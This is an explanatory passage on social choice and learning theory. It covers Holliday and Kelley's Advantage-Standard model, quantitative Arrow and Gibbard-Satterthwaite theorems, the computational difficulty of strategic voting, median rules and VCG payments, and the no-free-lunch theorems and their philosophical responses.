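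Their Advantage-Standard model separates two questions that independence treats as one. The advantage of x over y depends only on how voters rank x against y, and the simplest measure is x's margin of victory. The standard depends on everything else in the ballots. The group prefers x to y exactly when

Advantage(x, y) > Standard(x, y).

The advantage of y over x is the negative of x's advantage over y, and the standard is never below zero, so x and y can't both beat each other. Majority voting is the special case in which the standard is always zero.

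A voting rule called Split Cycle shows how a variable standard removes cycles. Suppose four voters rank the candidates ABC, two rank them BCA and three rank them CAB. A beats B by five votes, B beats C by three, and C beats A by one. The standard for one candidate to beat another depends on the chains of majority victories leading from the second candidate back to the first. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and the candidate's margin must exceed the strength of the strongest chain. The chain from A through B to C has victories of five and three, so C must beat A by more than three votes, and its margin of one is too small. The other two victories have to exceed a standard of one, and they do. The group therefore prefers A to B and B to C, with no preference between A and C. A wins because no candidate beats it.

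If B withdraws, the chain disappears, the standard falls to zero, and C beats A by five votes to four. The result between A and C can depend on B because the model gives up independence. B's presence can cancel C's victory over A, but it can never make A beat C, as it can under the Borda count.

Holliday and Kelley prove that a rule fits their model exactly when it meets two conditions. The first is Baigent's requirement that two sets of ballots with the same rankings of x against y never produce opposite strict preferences between x and y. The second is that the same change in how voters rank x against y can't help x in one context and hurt x in another. The second condition excludes a rule by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), which favours candidates who need the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on the ballots to beat everyone else.

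The model also requires some loss of consistency. By Baigent's theorem, any rule with at least four options that fits the model, respects unanimity and always produces a full ranking gives someone a veto. Holliday and Kelley discuss three rules that avoid this:

| Rule | When x beats y | What the group's preference lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gillies covering | A majority prefers x to y, and every option that beats x by majority also beats y | Many pairs have no ranking |
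| Ranked Pairs | x's victory survives when one accepts victories from the largest to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | Strict preference need not be transitive |
| Split Cycle | x's victory is not the narrowest in any majority cycle | Strict preference need not be transitive |

In the nine-voter example, the covering rule leaves all three candidates unranked, while the other two rules choose A. The covering rule satisfies the requirement that led Plott to weaken Arrow's condition, since the final choice doesn't depend on how one divides up the options along the way. It does this without giving anyone a veto, but it has to leave options unranked. Holliday and Kelley show that if a group's preferences are transitive and other options can only turn a strict preference into a tie, someone has a veto.

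In earlier theorems, weakening either independence or consistency alone led to another impossibility each time. Holliday and Kelley's result shows that those failures did not rule out weakening both. It also helps explain why some voting rules avoid a problem that the model wasn't designed to address. Under many rules that always elect a candidate who beats every other one by majority, an extra voter who ranks x first can cause x to lose. In 2001, Minimax was the only such rule known to avoid this problem, and researchers later found that Split Cycle avoids it too. Holliday and Kelley explain both cases by showing that the new voter reduces every rival's margin over x by one, while a single ballot can lower the standard by at most one. A rival who fell short of the standard before therefore still falls short.

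The model doesn't determine which standard is right. Covering, Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle all fit it and can choose different winners, so people who disagree about which voting rule to use may still disagree about which standard to use. But the question about standards is more precise, and all three rules are usable in real elections.

### Accepting a small chance of a cycle

Arrow's theorem shows only that a rule meeting the other conditions produces a cycle for some combination of rankings. With three options and n voters, there are 6ⁿ combinations of rankings without ties, and as *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) points out, the theorem guarantees a cycle in just one of them. For 20 voters, that is one in more than three million billion. A rule that satisfied independence and produced cycles that rarely would be good enough for any practical purpose.

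Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*, found a formula for the probability that no cycle occurs when voters choose their rankings independently and all six rankings are equally likely. In the simplest case, the group uses the same rule f for each pair, and reversing every vote reverses the result. Write each vote as +1 or −1, and write f as a sum of products of votes. For majority voting with three voters,

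f = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

Let W₁ be the sum of the squared coefficients of single votes, W₃ the sum for products of three votes, and so on. These numbers add up to 1, and

P(no cycle) = ¾(1 + W₁/3 + W₃/27 + W₅/243 + …).

For three voters, W₁ is ¾ and W₃ is ¼, so the probability of avoiding a cycle is 17/18. This matches a direct count, in which 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings produce a cycle. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a cycle under majority voting rises to about 8.8%.

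The formula also implies Arrow's theorem for this case. The probability can equal 1 only if W₁ is 1, so f must be a weighted sum of single votes. A weighted sum that depends on two or more votes can't always equal +1 or −1, so f must depend on only one voter, and the Pareto condition makes that voter a dictator.

Kalai extended this to rules that nearly avoid cycles. The rule must satisfy independence and be balanced, meaning that each pairwise comparison is equally likely to go either way. If such a rule differs from every dictatorship in at least a fraction δ of cases, the probability of a cycle is at least ε, a positive number that depends on δ but not on the number of voters. Adding voters therefore can't bring the probability below ε.

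The assumption of balance excluded many rules, such as those that favour the status quo. Mossel (2009) removed it in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) states the result most clearly. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0, again independent of the number of voters, such that if a rule satisfies independence and produces a cycle with probability at most δ, then it is ε-close to a rule that never produces one. The rules that never produce a cycle include dictatorships and, because this version doesn't assume the Pareto condition, some that ignore voters in other ways, such as a rule that always puts C last and decides between A and B by majority.

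Part of Mossel's proof is an approximate version of the swing-voter argument. If cycles are rare, two different voters can't both have a real chance of swinging two different pairs. This argument doesn't rule out rules like majority voting, in which each voter has only a tiny chance of swinging any pair. Mossel needed much more advanced mathematics to show that those rules produce cycles too often. Mossel also covered more than three options and some other ways of choosing rankings at random. *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010) then gave a more precise relationship between the probability of a cycle and the distance from a rule that never produces one.

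Accepting a few cycles therefore doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion if the rule must satisfy independence and voters' rankings are random in this sense. Real voters' rankings aren't random in this sense. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle, although it is nothing like a dictatorship. Mossel's theorem doesn't contradict this, because single-peaked voters never choose some of the six rankings. The chance of a cycle in a real election depends on how people's opinions are related, which has to be studied with surveys and ballot data.

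### Training AI on many people's preferences

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. They use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Scores can't form a cycle, so if the people disagree, a method that works for all their possible rankings must break one of Arrow's other conditions. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, summarise two papers on this problem. Qiu (2025) proves an impossibility like Arrow's for systems that learn from a limited sample of preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that a linear reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of a response's features, can break the Pareto condition by giving a higher score to a response that is worse in every respect.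 This result is more worrying because most workarounds for voting preserve the Pareto condition and give up something else. However, it concerns linear models, and more flexible reward models may not have this problem.

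## Strategic voting and the hope that computation would prevent it

Arrow's theorem takes the voters' rankings as given, but voters who can guess how others will vote may do better by reporting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that hardly any voting rule prevents this. Suppose a rule accepts any rankings, always picks a single winner without using chance, and gives at least three candidates a way to win. Then either the rule always elects one particular voter's favourite, or a voter can gain by lying for some combination of rankings.

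Conitzer and Walsh give a small example in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Three voters choose among A, B and C. The candidate with the most first-place votes wins, and ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. Voter 1 ranks A first, voter 2 ranks B first, and voter 3 prefers C to B and B to A. If voter 3 votes honestly, all three candidates tie and A wins, which is voter 3's worst result. If voter 3 ranks B first instead, B wins.

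Researchers call strategic voting "manipulation", though many people would see nothing wrong with it. But it gives well-informed voters more influence than others, and a candidate most people like can lose because everyone expects that candidate to do badly.

Adding chance to the rule doesn't help much. Gibbard proved in 1977 that any random rule that never rewards lying is a lottery over rules in which either at most one voter affects the result or at most two candidates can win. One such lottery draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. But with ten candidates, someone who would beat every rival head to head would win only 20% of the time.

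### Making a profitable lie hard to find

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, accepted that voters can sometimes benefit from lying about their preferences, and looked for a voting rule under which finding such a lie would take too long. They assumed that the manipulator knows every other vote and wants a particular candidate to win.

Under many familiar rules, including plurality and the Borda count, a manipulator can easily find a ballot that makes a chosen candidate c win, if one exists. The manipulator ranks c first, then fills each place below with any remaining candidate who can be ranked there without beating c. If no candidate fits a place, c can't win. The method works whenever the highest score wins, a candidate's score depends only on which rivals the manipulator ranks below that candidate, and ranking more rivals below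 a candidate never lowers that candidate's score.

The method fails for a rule called second-order Copeland, which chess federations use in some form to break ties. The winner is the candidate who wins the most pairwise contests. A tie goes to the candidate whose defeated opponents have the most wins in total. Moving one candidate up or down the ballot can therefore change the scores of others.

Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is NP-complete by encoding a version of 3-SAT as an election. Each variable has two candidates, one for "true" and one for "false", who are tied with each other until the manipulator votes. Each clause has a candidate who has beaten the three candidates for its literals. The clause candidates have as many wins as c, but each is three points behind on the tie-break and catches up only if all three of those literal candidates win their remaining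 contests. A literal counts as true if its candidate loses. Then c wins outright exactly when every clause contains a true literal, so finding a ballot that makes c win outright means solving the 3-SAT problem.

In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved a similar result for the single transferable vote (STV), which Ireland uses to elect its president. STV repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the next choice. These results mean that no fast method finds every successful manipulation unless P = NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 did not settle whether P = NP.

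### How many candidates the barrier needs

The early proofs let the number of candidates grow without limit. With four candidates there are only 24 possible rankings, so a manipulator can try them all. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, showed that elections with few candidates can still be hard to manipulate if a coalition's members have votes of different weights, as shareholders do.

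The veto rule shows why. Each voter opposes one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. A coalition that wants A to win may have to divide its vetoes equally between B and C. Splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete, though it is easy if the numbers are small.

The table gives some of the results that Conitzer and Walsh collect. "Hard" means that it is NP-complete to decide whether the manipulators can make a chosen candidate win.

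| Rule | One manipulator, any number of candidates | Two or more manipulators, any number of candidates | Coalition with weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Veto | Easy | Easy | Hard from 3 candidates |
| Borda count | Easy | Hard | Hard from 3 candidates |
| Ranked Pairs | Hard | Hard | Hard from 5 candidates |
| STV | Hard | Hard | Hard from 3 candidates |

### Why hard rules were usually easy to manipulate

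A problem can be NP-hard even if most of its cases are easy. Bartholdi and colleagues knew this, and would have preferred the reliable difficulty that cryptography aims for. They answered that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness, since it shows only that a voter can gain by lying in some elections.

Several researchers then tried to design rules that were usually hard to manipulate, but failed. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, explained why with a simple method. The manipulators first vote in any way, which produces a winner, w. Then, for each other candidate d, they all rank d first and w last to see whether the winner changes.

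This method finds every possible winner if the manipulators can make either of exactly two candidates win, and if, whenever they can make d win, putting d first and w last stops w from winning. If a fraction p of manipulable elections meet both conditions, the method succeeds in at least that fraction of them. The argument doesn't depend on how votes are distributed, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular share of elections is manipulable.

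Conitzer and Sandholm tested the conditions on eight common rules in simulated elections with three candidates and one manipulator. When the votes were noisy copies of one true ranking, nearly all manipulable elections met both conditions once there were enough voters. With completely random votes, the share still rose above 70% for every rule. A voting rule can avoid the result by counting only ballots that contain the solution to a hard factoring problem, but ballots would then no longer simply express support for candidates.

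STV had seemed the most promising rule in actual use. The best earlier upper bound on a single manipulator's search grows like 1.62^m, where m is the number of candidates, and exceeds 10^26 for 128 candidates. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) found that on random votes, the search actually grew like 1.008^m. Walsh got similar results by resampling the votes of ten teams of scientists on 32 routes for a NASA spacecraft, and the votes of a university hiring committee. In almost all of the millions of test elections, a computer could easily find a manipulation or prove that there was none.

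*Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* (Walsh, 2011) does report some hard cases under the veto rule. They occurred when the manipulators' opponents had left the election evenly balanced and the votes were highly correlated. Adding one uncorrelated voter made the problem easy again.

### How often a lie succeeds

Other researchers asked how common profitable lies are when voters choose their rankings independently and all rankings are equally likely. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved the first general result in 2008, for three candidates and neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) also covers rules that aren't neutral. The proof there shows that if lies rarely succeed, the choice between two candidates hardly depends on the third.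 One can then construct a rule that satisfies independence and rarely produces a cycle, and quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem severely restrict such rules.

With only three candidates, a voter can try all six rankings, so these results don't bear directly on computational barriers. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended them to neutral rules with four or more candidates. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the neutrality requirement. This matters because a rule that breaks ties often can't treat all voters and all candidates alike. If two voters disagree about two candidates, for instance, the rule has to favor one of the voters or one of the candidates.

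In the table, n is the number of voters, k is the number of candidates, and C is a positive constant that can differ between rows. The distance ε is the share of all combinations of rankings for which one would have to change the winner to turn the rule into one that escapes the theorem, such as a dictatorship.

| Result | Candidates | Must the rule be neutral? | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
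| Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan | 3 | Yes | Cε²/n that a random lie by a random voter succeeds |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | No | Cε⁶/n for the same event, with C extremely small |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | Yes | ε²/(10⁴n³k³⁰) that some voter could gain by lying |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | No | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶) that some voter could gain by lying |

These probabilities shrink only polynomially as elections grow, so lies that benefit the voter can't become exponentially rare. Isaksson and colleagues also proved that a random voter who shuffles four neighbouring names on the ballot succeeds with a probability that shrinks only polynomially, so computational hardness can't make every manipulation hard to find.

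But the guaranteed probabilities are almost useless in practice. With 1,000 voters, five candidates and ε = 0.1, Isaksson and colleagues' formula gives about one chance in 10³⁶, and Mossel and Rácz's gives about one in 10³⁷¹. Mossel and Rácz state that their bound is not tight and that they didn't try to optimise it.

A single voter's chance of gaining by voting strategically falls as the electorate grows. Under plurality with n voters, it is at most of order 1/√n, and *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) reviews similar results for other rules. A large electorate therefore protects against a single strategic voter, whether or not the manipulation is hard to compute. Coalitions are more dangerous. Conitzer and Walsh report that, for a very large class of rules and under some assumptions about votes, a coalition almost always fails if its size grows more slowly than √n (1,000 in an electorate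 of a million) and almost always succeeds if it grows faster.

### When voters' opinions are related

Friedgut and colleagues acknowledged that real votes are not uniformly random, and that only a few voters might be able to find a useful lie. No theorem of this kind can cover every pattern of voting, because in some patterns nobody gains by lying.

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) studies a model in which each voter adopts one shared ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. In a large electorate with m candidates, some group can almost always gain by voting insincerely under plurality if θ is below (m − 2)/(3m − 2), and almost never if θ is above it. With four candidates, the threshold is 20%. If the top two candidates go to a runoff, it falls to about 6%. Under STV, any positive θ makes manipulation almost impossible.

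The model also predicts fairly accurately which rules are more vulnerable in two collections of real data, one from the electoral reform group FairVote and one from Netflix. STV does well in such data too. In most of these elections no group could gain by lying, so STV's advantage there doesn't come from computational difficulty. Durand counts elections in which a group could have gained, but the data don't show whether anyone tried.

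Patterns in voters' preferences can also make manipulation easier to compute. Walsh's survey reports that manipulating a weighted veto election becomes easy when preferences are single-peaked, though manipulating STV remains hard.

### Moulin's median rules

Single-peaked preferences also allow a rule that never rewards lying. Suppose three people must agree on a tax rate, and their favourite rates are 20%, 30% and 70%. If the group adopts the median, 30%, the person who wants 70% can't raise it by asking for 100%, and asking for less than 30% would lower it. Nobody else can gain by lying either.

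In 1980 Hervé Moulin determined which other rules have this property. If a rule uses only the voters' favourite points, treats all n voters alike and never lets a voter gain by lying, it must choose the median of those n points and n + 1 fixed points, which can be thought of as the favourites of phantom voters. In the example, phantoms at 0%, 0%, 100% and 100% give the ordinary median. With phantoms at 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%, the rate stays at 50% unless all three people want to move it in the same direction, in which case it moves to the favourite closest to 50%.

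Moulin's theorem is a matching limit, because it describes every rule of this kind. But it assumes that all voters' preferences are single-peaked along the same line. Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting ballots that don't fit wouldn't help, because it would force some voters to lie. Median rules also don't stop someone from voting twice.

### Payments that make honesty optimal

Another workaround uses money. In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves generalised an auction that William Vickrey had designed in 1961. Each person reports what every option is worth to them, and the group chooses the option with the highest total. Each person then pays for whatever loss their report causes the others. If vⱼ(x) is the value that person j reports for option x, and x* is the chosen option, person i pays

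max over x of Σ(j ≠ i) vⱼ(x) − Σ(j ≠ i) vⱼ(x*).

Person i's report cannot change the first term, so after paying, i is left with i's own value for x* plus the others' reported values for it, minus a fixed amount. Person i therefore wants the group to choose the option with the highest total of these values, and reporting honestly ensures that it does.

Suppose a park is worth $30 to Ann, while a library is worth $10 to Bob and $15 to Carol. If everyone is honest, the park wins by $30 to $25, and Ann pays $25. If Carol claims $25, the library wins, but she pays $20 for something worth $15 to her, because without her report the park would have won by $30 to $10.

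These Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments work for any number of options, whether or not preferences are single-peaked. As Conitzer and Sandholm note, the payments do require that people can pay and have quasilinear utility, meaning a dollar is worth the same to a person whichever option wins. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that, if people may value the options in any way and the group always chooses the option with the highest total value, only payments of Groves's general form make honesty optimal. They also showed that such payments can't always add up to zero, so the group may have to give money away or find it elsewhere.

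The scheme also doesn't prevent collusion. If Bob and Carol each claim $100, the library wins and neither pays anything, because it would still have won if either one had not reported. Another objection in politics is that a rich person may offer more for something they want less. Money provides the common scale that utilities lack, but it doesn't show whose need is greater.

### What the computational approach left behind

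Moulin's rules and the payment schemes rely on assumptions about people's preferences, and one can at least argue about whether those assumptions hold in a particular setting. The computational approach depended on typical elections being as hard to manipulate as the hardest ones. Nobody had a good reason to expect this, and experiments found that elections were usually easy to manipulate under the rules people wanted to use.

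The work still helped create a large field, computational social choice, which studies much more than lying voters. One question is whether a candidate can still win once some of the votes are in, which organisers can use to decide when to stop collecting preferences. Conitzer and Walsh note that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's original problem is a special case of this question. Researchers also study how the person running an election could change the result by adding candidates or bribing voters. Under plurality, for example, choosing which spoiler candidates to add is NP-hard, but choosing which voters to remove so that the current winner loses is easy.

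The attempt to show that manipulation is common also produced new mathematics. Isaksson and colleagues divided the space of all possible elections into regions according to who wins, and proved that the places where at least three regions meet can't be too small. They knew of no earlier result of this kind for more than two regions.

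## The no-free-lunch theorems and what justifies a learning method

The theorems about random elections in the previous section gave every combination of rankings equal weight. The no-free-lunch theorems give equal weight to every problem a machine learning method could face. Such a method uses examples with known answers, called training data, to predict the answers in new cases. On average across all these problems, no method predicts new cases better than any other, or better than tossing a coin.

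The no-free-lunch theorems raise a problem similar to one David Hume posed in the 18th century, when he asked why we expect the future to resemble the past. We can't show by logic that it will, because a world that suddenly changes involves no contradiction. We can't show it from experience either, because any argument from past experience to the future already assumes that the two are alike. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, compare the theorems to the part of Hume's argument about logic. A way around the theorems might therefore answer Hume, or it might only rely on another assumption that raises the same question.

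### Three inputs and eight functions

Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C. A function labels each input 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions, from 000 to 111. A learning method is given the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. The table compares three methods. "More of the same" predicts the label that A and B share, or 0 if they differ. "The opposite" predicts the label that "more of the same" doesn't, and "always 1" predicts 1 regardless of the data.

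| Labels of A and B | Functions that remain possible | More of the same | The opposite | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 and 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 010 and 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 100 and 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 110 and 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In each row, any prediction is right for one of the two remaining functions and wrong for the other. Each method is therefore wrong for four of the eight functions, an average error of one half. All 16 possible methods have this same average error, as does any method that makes random choices.

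The general theorem comes from Wolpert (1996), *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Let c be a method's error on inputs outside the training data, and let m be the number of training examples. If every wrong label counts equally, as is usual, the sum of P(c | f, m) over all functions f is the same for every learning method. With two labels, the average error is one half.

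Wolpert compares cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, with anti-cross-validation. Both hold back part of the data and train each method on the rest. Cross-validation then picks the method that makes the fewest errors on the held-back data, while anti-cross-validation picks the one that makes the most. Averaged over all functions, the two do equally well.

### The theorem for search

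Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for methods that search for the best of many options. The options form a finite set, and an unknown function f gives each one a value from another finite set. A search method examines one option at a time and uses the values found so far to decide where to look next. It never examines the same option twice. If d is the list of values found after m steps, then for any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

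Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all functions f. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for both methods. When the goal is a high value, a method that climbs towards higher values does no better on average than one that heads for lower values. If all functions have equal weight, the values already found give no information about the next one, so it doesn't matter where the method looks.

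The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions, and later work found exactly which ones. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the inputs always gives a function in the set. When all functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods have the same average performance exactly when the set is closed under permutation. For example, the set {100, 010, 001} is closed, and any search for the 1 takes two steps on average. The set {100, 010} is not closed, and searching from left to right takes 1.5 steps on average, while starting at the right-hand end takes 2.5.

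Very few sets of functions are closed under permutation. With three inputs and two possible values, only 16 of the 256 sets are, counting the empty set, and with four inputs only 32 of 65,536 are. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, conclude that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such a set. They also found the exact condition for a no-free-lunch result when functions have different probabilities. Any two functions that take each value the same number of times must be equally likely. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls this condition block uniformity. For example, the functions 100 and 010 must have the same probability, but 111 may have a different one.

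### Problems outside the theorems

*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that the theorems don't extend to functions of a real number, except in a few extreme cases. The proof requires random functions to be measurable, a standard technical condition in probability theory. A function with an unrelated random value at every real number doesn't meet this condition, so the proof excludes the kind of disorder that makes all search methods perform equally well. The result therefore assumes some regularity without giving a reason to expect it in the world. It may also matter little in practice, because computers store numbers with finitely many digits, and Wolpert and Macready's theorem covers finite sets.

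Co-evolution is a different kind of exception. Candidates compete against opponents, and the goal is to find a candidate that does well against all of them. Wolpert and Macready showed in 2005 that some methods for finding such a candidate are better than others, whatever the opponents are like.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose each of three strategies either beats or loses to each of two opponents, and all 64 possible tables of results are equally likely. A player wants a strategy that beats both opponents and may play two trial games before choosing. If the first strategy loses its first game, it can't beat both opponents, so the player should use the second game to test another strategy. A player who does this chooses a successful strategy in 32 of the 64 cases, compared with 28 for a player who tests the losing strategy again.

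This advantage needs no assumption about the world, but it comes entirely from not wasting trials. The results of past games still give no information about the next one, so the exception is irrelevant to Hume's question.

### Why equal weight matters

Giving every function equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a sequence of a million 1s. If all binary sequences are equally likely, the next digit still has a 50% chance of being 0.

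Equal weight is also ambiguous. In the three-input example, one could give equal weight to each possible number of 1s instead of to each function. The function 111 would then have probability 1/4, while 110, 101 and 011 would have 1/12 each. Both weightings look neutral, but this one allows learning because, after two 1s, the probability of a third would be 3/4, whereas with equal weight on each function it would stay at 1/2.

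*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) weights all functions equally to show what a method's success depends on, without claiming that they are equally likely. The chance of any given level of performance is a sum over functions, where each term is a function's probability times a number that describes how the method does on it. A method therefore does well if it suits the functions that are likely to occur. To justify a particular method, one has to say which functions are more likely and show that the method suits them, not just point out that real functions aren't equally likely.

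Wolpert goes further and averages over all possible probability distributions on the functions. The methods again come out equal, so any advantage one method has over another on some distributions is cancelled by its disadvantage on the rest. But by symmetry, each of the eight functions in the example has an average probability of 1/8 across all distributions. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that this repeats the original assumption at a higher level, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object in much the same way. They add that Wolpert needs to justify using these weights at least as much as critics need to justify rejecting them.

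Both sides are partly right. The average over all possible problems gives no reason to believe that all learning methods are equally good, but rejecting that average doesn't show that any method is good.

A weaker theorem holds without averaging over situations. For every method that turns data into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. In a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, if the training data cover at most half of the possible inputs, there is a situation in which the method has an expected error of at least a quarter and another method would make no errors. Every such method therefore has a bias, meaning it suits some situations better than others.

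### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every method has a bias, but argue that many standard methods let the user choose it. Such a method has two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules for making predictions. The best-known example is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the model has |F| rules and there are n independent examples from the same source as the future cases, the expected error of ERM's choice exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most

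√(ln |F| / 2n).

With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. A rule's error on a large sample is usually close to its true error, and the logarithm accounts for the chance that one of many bad rules looks good by luck. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training errors, approaches the worst rule in the model just as quickly. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the methods it chooses between, and anti-cross-validation approaches the worst of them.

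In the three-input example, suppose the model contains only 000 and 111, and the labels of A and B are both 1. ERM predicts 1 for the third input, which is right if the true function is in the model but wrong for half of the eight functions. The guarantee and the theorem are compatible because ERM is guaranteed only to come close to the best rule in the model. If all labellings of a large set of inputs are equally likely, even the best rule in a modest model is almost certain to be wrong on about half the inputs.

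Wolpert objects that a user needs to know the expected error on unseen inputs, given the training data, and that these guarantees measure something else. They usually count errors on all inputs, including any in the training data. They also hold the true function fixed and average over possible training sets, whereas a user has the data and doesn't know the function. Deriving the error the user needs from such a guarantee requires an assumption about which functions are likely.

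Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the two ways of counting errors give nearly the same result in practice. This answers the complaint about counting, but not the one about what is known and unknown. If all functions were equally likely, a small model would almost never fit a large training set well, and when it did, its expected error on unseen inputs would still be one half.

The guarantees are useful because they separate two questions that the no-free-lunch theorems combine. They show that ERM makes good use of any model, but not whether the model is good. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

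Hume's question therefore now applies to the choice of model and to the assumption that future cases come from the same source as the examples, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that every inference from experience needs some assumption, but that different inferences can rest on different assumptions. An engineer can defend a model with what is known about the task, which is easier than defending the uniformity of nature. But that knowledge also came from experience, so Hume's circle becomes a regress, in which each assumption rests on an earlier inference.

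Even the separation is less clear for deep learning, because a neural network can represent so many functions that the choice of model explains little. Much of the bias lies in the network's design and training.

### Compressible data and simple networks

Goldblum and colleagues propose a preference for simplicity as the missing bias. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Very few strings have short programs. If all strings of n bits are equally likely, the chance that a string has a program at least k bits shorter than the string itself is at most 2^(1−k).

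Goldblum and colleagues derive their own no-free-lunch theorem from this. If the labels of a large dataset are random, with high probability no classifier whose program is much shorter than the list of labels can fit them appreciably better than guessing. But real datasets are not random. Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary file compressor to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of speech recordings to 8.36 gigabytes. When they shuffled the data first, the compressed files were 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes, so part of the compression came from the order of the data.

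Labels are often compressible too. If a network predicts them better than chance, one can encode them by storing the network and a short record of its errors. For most of the tabular datasets tested, which had equal numbers of examples for each label, this took much less space than listing the labels.

Goldblum and colleagues next tested convolutional networks on data the networks were not designed for. Convolutional networks suit images because they look for the same pattern in different places. The researchers turned each row of a table into a small image with one pixel for each feature, so neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The tasks included predicting clicks and airline delays. The networks still did well, and a mathematical limit on their error was close to their actual error. The limit resembles the one for ERM, but uses the length of the compressed network instead of the size of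 the model.

They also tested whether language models assign higher probability to simple sequences. They generated each sequence from a formula that combines the number 2 and the position i using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for that sequence. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

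GPT-3 could have learned its preference for simplicity from its training text, so the researchers repeated the test with untrained versions of GPT-2 that had random parameters. They generated 100,000 sequences of length 100 from untrained models and another 100,000 from a trained one. Both sets were simpler on average than random sequences. In a separate test with sequences of length 10, the trained model had the stronger preference for simplicity.

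Goldblum and colleagues conclude that people need not pick a special method for each problem. They combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a larger one, ViT-B/16, and added a penalty for relying on the larger one. The small network alone did better on small datasets and the large one on the large dataset, while the combination did well on both. They also calculate that if someone used 20,000 test examples to choose among 100 million models, the chosen model's true error would probably exceed its measured error by less than 3.4 percentage points, though their formula gives about 2.4.

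The experiments are good evidence that the equal-weight assumption is wrong for the data people use, and that one kind of bias works for many tasks. This improves on choosing a separate model for each task. But people tend to collect and share datasets they expect to be learnable, so these may be simpler than data in general. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee that a model can solve a problem. In a 2024 study that Goldblum and colleagues cite, transformers, the networks behind most language models, failed to solve some simple problems with a recursive structure.

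Wolpert had already answered a similar argument from Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, who also used program length to favour simple functions. He says this preference is itself an assumption about which functions are likely, so their result is consistent with the theorems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the assumption as weak because it requires only that the world has some structure, of any kind.

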